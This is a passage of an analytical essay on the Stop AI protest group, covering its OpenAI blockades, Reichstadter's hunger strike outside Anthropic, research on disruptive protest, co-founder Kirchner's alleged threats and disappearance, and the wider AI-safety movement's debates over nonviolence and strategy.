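Reichstadter said more, but very little of it was self-criticism. In September 2025, on the sixteenth day of his hunger strike, he told an interviewer that he had talked to hundreds or thousands of people on the street, and that many agreed at once that AI would "end up killing us all". When they discussed why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction from AI, was not on hunger strike too, Reichstadter said that people "can find many different reasons not to do things". He seems to have thought that the movement lacked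 courage, and he did not consider whether his own tactics had put people off.

He had used direct action before Stop AI existed. In 2022, according to Fortune, he chained himself to a security fence and climbed to the top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In late 2025 he was still calling for "direct nonviolent action immediately".

His September remarks are in tension with the success he claimed in December. If people on the street already believed that AI might kill them, the movement lacked people willing to act more than it lacked publicity, and publicity would help only if it brought in such people.

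### What the attention amounted to

Part of Reichstadter's claim is easy to confirm. Police arrested people for blocking doors, prosecutors charged them, and reporters covered both. The charges also made the subpoena possible, since without them there would have been no trial at which the defense could seek Altman's testimony. But Reichstadter also said that Altman would have to "testify to the fact that he is consciously endangering the existence of humanity". A subpoena only orders a witness to appear, and the court quashed this one before Altman testified.

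"Around the world" is harder to check for December 2025. The Israeli and British reports on Kaufmyn's conviction and sentence came out in 2026, so foreign coverage existed by then, and it stemmed from the February blockade. But that coverage was about a woman going to jail, and its existence doesn't establish that it persuaded anyone.

Local interest in the case had faded by the time it reached a jury. On the morning Kaufmyn's trial opened, about 20 members of Stop AI held a press conference on the steps of City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn said that many people were probably watching the livestream, and that the court had only told her the previous Thursday to appear. The short notice is a reasonable excuse for the poor press attendance that morning, but Stop AI had planned since 2024 to use a trial as its platform. Gazetteer SF's reporter concluded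 that the group had "struggled to gain traction" in San Francisco even though criticism of AI was widespread.

Stop AI had also promised that the trial would be the first in history in which "a jury of normal people" was asked about the threat of extinction. The jurors had to decide only whether Kaufmyn had committed a crime, so their verdict does not show what they thought about AI.

There is no sign that the blockades changed OpenAI's conduct, and the company went on trying to build AGI. The campaign does not appear to have led to any law.

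It is unclear how much the blockades changed public opinion. In the notes to two *For Humanity* episodes from March and April 2026, The AI Risk Network put public agreement about the danger at around 80 percent. But a majority in the poll cited in Stop AI's proposal already supported preventing superintelligence a year before the first blockade, and Sherman was citing similar figures when the campaign had barely begun. The questions were not the same in all these polls, so they cannot show how much opinion moved. Measuring the blockades' effect would require comparing people who had heard of them with similar people who had not, and nobody seems to have done so.

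Public concern has also shifted away from extinction, the founders' main subject. In March 2026, Sherman discussed Google search data with Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation, a group of advertising and communications professionals who work on AI risk. Searches about AI and jobs, children or suicide were overtaking searches about AI and extinction. The blockades were meant to warn people about extinction, so they probably did not cause this shift.

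The same shift was visible outside OpenAI on October 20, 2026, when about two dozen people rallied with signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), the organizer was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched in August. It held rallies in 50 American cities that day and asked for a pause while Congress and the public set rules, which is closer to PauseAI's position than to a permanent ban.

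### The comparison with Birmingham

Reichstadter's model for turning arrests into political change was the Birmingham children's march, which he said had "changed the public perception of an entire country". He hoped arrests over AI would likewise change the public's mind first and then the government's.

Research on the period gives him some support. *Agenda Seeding* (2020), by the political scientist Omar Wasow, examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that nonviolent protests increased news coverage, congressional speeches and public concern about civil rights. In counties near such protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by about two percentage points. So a disruptive minority can change what a hostile majority talks about and how some of its members vote.

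Wasow found, however, that nonviolent protest was particularly effective when the police or vigilantes responded with repression. In Birmingham, the police turned dogs and fire hoses on children in front of cameras. In San Francisco, officers offered the protesters a place on the sidewalk, wrote citations and cut a chain, and that restraint gave viewers little reason to side with the protesters.

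Birmingham differed from the OpenAI blockades in other ways. The marchers were challenging segregation in the city where they lived, so television coverage of the response to them showed the injustice itself, whereas chaining a door cannot show anyone what superintelligence might do. Hundreds of marchers also filled the jails while a boycott hurt downtown stores, and local business leaders could make concessions, such as desegregating lunch counters. Stop AI had only a handful of people to arrest, and it wanted OpenAI to abandon its central purpose.

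Disruption can also drive supporters away. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people learned about protests by various movements, including campaigns for animal rights and against abortion. Some protests were moderate, while others involved tactics such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. In all six, participants supported a movement less when it used the more extreme tactics, and in five they also became less supportive of its cause. They tended to see those tactics as immoral and to identify less with the activists who used them.

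The experiments are a warning for Stop AI, but they don't prove that the blockades backfired. They measured immediate reactions, and the researchers accepted that extreme protest can also raise awareness and put pressure on institutions. Blocking the road outside OpenAI in September 2024 was fairly close to what they tested. The February sit-in was much milder. It inconvenienced few people and few heard about it, so it probably had little effect on opinion either way.

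### Thirty days outside Anthropic

Reichstadter began his hunger strike on September 1, 2025, with a folding chair and an A-frame outside Anthropic's office on Howard Street. He took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He called on Anthropic's managers and employees to stop work he said was harming society and to help repair the damage. He also wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the risk to humanity and call for an end to the technology's development.

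His reasons were personal as well as political. He told the interviewer on day 16 that he could not live with himself if he let society "sleepwalk into disaster", or if he did less than everything in his power to ensure a world for his children. Wilkins quoted him in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic’s Headquarters* as saying that stopping the race was "the responsibility of all of us".

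Reichstadter's hunger strike avoided some of the blockades' problems, though he is not on record describing it as a correction to them. The police had little reason to arrest him, and Amodei could have granted a meeting without giving up his company. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

The strike did prompt two men in London to follow his example outside Google DeepMind. One of them later released a 22-minute documentary, which he presented in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* as his answer to a skeptic who had doubted that the protest would do any good. He cited coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and support from DeepMind employees. He was judging his own protest, however, and support from some employees is much less than a change in company policy. There is no similar record of activists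 elsewhere copying the blockades.

### Kirchner's expulsion and disappearance

Stop AI said in a public statement on November 22, 2025, that earlier that week Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds. Fortune identified the member as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. According to the statement, Kirchner's behavior and his remarks renouncing nonviolence made the member fear that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group said it had kept him from the money, told the police about its concerns and expelled him.

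Stop AI's leaders met Kirchner later on the day of the alleged assault. They said he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. They were still in contact with him on the evening of Thursday, November 20. The next morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked and no sign of him.

That Friday, Kirchner posted online that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Hours later, shortly before 11 a.m., San Francisco police received a 911 call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices in Mission Bay. Fortune reported that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". A police radio recording included an allegation that he might have bought weapons.

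OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside, to take off their badges when they left, and to avoid wearing its logo. No attack took place, and a senior member of its security team later wrote that there was no indication of "active threat activity".

Stop AI said that it knew of no specific threat, and that when its leaders were last in touch with Kirchner, they did not believe he had a weapon or the means to get one. But the callers described a plan to kill people. Fortune did not identify them, so it is unclear whether they had heard a threat from Kirchner himself or were passing on someone else's fears. Kirchner did not immediately answer a reporter's request for comment, and no court has ruled on the allegations. He was still missing in July 2026.

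Stop AI had promised in its proposal to condemn anyone who turned violent, and it kept that promise by going to the police about its own co-founder. But it ended its statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One critic called this inappropriate when hundreds of people had reason to fear that Kirchner would hurt them. The episode also brought the group national publicity, though not the kind either founder had wanted from the blockades.

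### Lessons from Stop AI, its critics and Sherman

In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The 20-year-old suspect had joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group said he stopped posting after getting a firm yes. It also said it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025, and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements".

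Reichstadter's position is less clear than that announcement suggests. Gazetteer SF described him as currently affiliated with Stop AI when he stood beside Kaufmyn at the opening of her trial. He may have lost his formal role but kept his friends in the group. By April 2026 Stop AI had a strong reason to distance itself somewhat from its founders, but it did not explain why it had removed him.

None of the group's later statements calls the blockades a mistake. When a reporter asked about Kirchner at the City Hall press conference, Kaufmyn appealed to him through the livestream camera to get in touch, adding that "we can all learn from our past mistakes", without saying what the mistakes were. Valerie Sizemore, one of five co-leaders, told Fortune that nonviolent organizing had become more important after the firebombing because it gives people "something other than violence to do". This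 is a sensible hope, but Kirchner had more nonviolent organizing to do than almost anyone, and if Stop AI's account is accurate, it was not enough.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune that she had "kicked" the two founders out over their plans to break the law. Her organization makes volunteers sign a commitment to nonviolence and to obeying the law, turns away protest signs with violent imagery, and assigns someone to keep protesters from blocking the sidewalk. These rules are easier to enforce at a demonstration than on an open internet forum. The firebombing suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server, though PauseAI said that none of them explicitly called for violence.

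Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article about Stop AI, blamed the message more than the organization. She argued that apocalyptic language can radicalize "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence, and she counted the lockdown at OpenAI among the warning signs. Her argument has some force against a group that put the chance of extinction above 99 percent, because a person who believes that has few reasons to be patient. But many people have heard such warnings without threatening anyone, and two cases cannot establish what caused either. The warnings could also be true even if they risk radicalizing people.

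Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, cautioned against treating peaceful campaigners and violent extremists as one movement. He pointed to the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery. He thought shutting groups like Stop AI out of the debate could make violence more likely.

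Sherman doubted that the movement was getting results. In March 2026 he went to Brussels for PauseCon, a gathering of PauseAI volunteers, and the episode notes summed up his message: "Nothing is working. Not fast enough. Not at the scale we need." His criticism covered the whole movement and did not single out the blockades. He was troubled that almost nobody was showing up despite 80 percent public support.

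By April Sherman had a partial explanation, that most people understood the risk but felt powerless. Reichstadter's diagnosis was similar, but he thought people lacked courage, while Sherman thought they lacked a reason to believe they could win. Sherman found examples of people winning in local fights against data centers. In May he interviewed Elena Schlossberg, whose coalition in Prince William County, Virginia, had spent four years fighting Amazon and the utility Dominion Energy over a power line and eventually won. In a June episode, according to The AI Risk Network, he argued that when a town stops a project by one of the world's largest companies, it becomes harder to believe that the public is powerless.

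Schlossberg's neighbors were fighting a specific project that would have raised their electricity bills. The protesters who sat down at OpenAI's doors wanted a worldwide ban and could not offer onlookers a smaller victory along the way. Sherman had also come to doubt that laws and treaties alone would be enough, and wanted to make unsafe AI bad for business. A long blockade of a busy office might have helped, but the one in February cost OpenAI almost nothing.
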